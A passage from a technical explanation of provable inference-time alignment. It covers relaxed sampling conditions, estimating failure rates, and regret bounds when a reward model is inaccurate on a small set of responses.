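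Some theorems that require a condition on every input still hold, with a slightly weaker guarantee, if the condition fails on a few inputs. Sampling can test this relaxed condition, but it can't verify that a condition holds on every input. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example.

Their algorithm steers a generative model towards high reward by accepting or rejecting its proposals at each step, depending on each proposal's estimated value relative to a learned threshold. The original theorem assumes that, from every partly generated response, at most a fraction $c$ of proposals reach the threshold. If more do, the algorithm accepts too many proposals indiscriminately, and its output may drift from the intended distribution.

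The relaxed theorem allows the condition to fail on a fraction $\zeta$ of the partial responses that the algorithm visits at a given step. The old argument still applies wherever the condition holds. The remaining partial responses add at most $\zeta$ to the average error of that step, because the distance between the actual and intended distributions can't exceed 1.

Madhow and colleagues then tested the condition with $c=1/2$ on a language model. They generated 50 responses and drew 20 new proposals from every partial response. A partial response passed if at least 10 of its 20 proposals stayed within the threshold. One of the 50 partial responses failed at each of five steps, and none failed at the other steps. The estimates of $\zeta$ therefore sum to 0.10, which is the estimated addition to the error bound on the final output.

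That figure is an estimate, not a confidence limit. A step with no failures in 50 responses could still have a failure rate of up to 6%, and these limits sum to more than 1 over 19 or more steps, so the resulting bound is uninformative. Counting whole responses gives a more useful bound. At most 5 of the 50 had a failure at any step, so with 95% confidence fewer than about 20% of responses do, ignoring the noise from using only 20 proposals. A few thousand more responses would be enough to check the estimate.

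This condition is about the sampling thresholds, not the reward model's error, but the same argument works for uniform accuracy. Suppose that true rewards and scores lie between 0 and 1, and that the reward model's error is at most $\varepsilon$ except on some set of responses. If the chosen policy gives responses from that set with probability $\zeta_{\hat\pi}$ and the comparator does so with probability $\zeta_{\pi^*}$, the regret decomposition gives

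$$\text{regret}\le2\varepsilon+\zeta_{\hat\pi}+\zeta_{\pi^*}+\text{optimisation gap}$$

The probabilities must refer to these two policies. In the example, a test on the reference policy's responses would almost certainly miss C. But for the policy that maximises the score, $\zeta_{\hat\pi}$ is 1, so one accurate label would reveal the error.

If people measure the true reward of 740 responses from the optimised policy and the reward model's score is within 0.05 of it every time, then $\zeta_{\hat\pi}$ is below about 0.004, and the overrating term is at most 0.054. Measuring each reward that precisely may take many raters, and therefore many more than 740 judgments.

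Testing on the reference policy can still make sense if the developer knows a limit on the density ratio. For best-of-100 sampling, the share of badly scored responses is at most 100 times the reference policy's share, so the same assurance takes 74,000 clean responses instead of 740. But one test then covers every policy whose density ratio is at most 100, including comparators and policies the developer hasn't trained yet. For a comparator that exceeds this limit, such as a human expert, the developer needs a separate sample of its responses to estimate $\zeta_{\pi^*}$.
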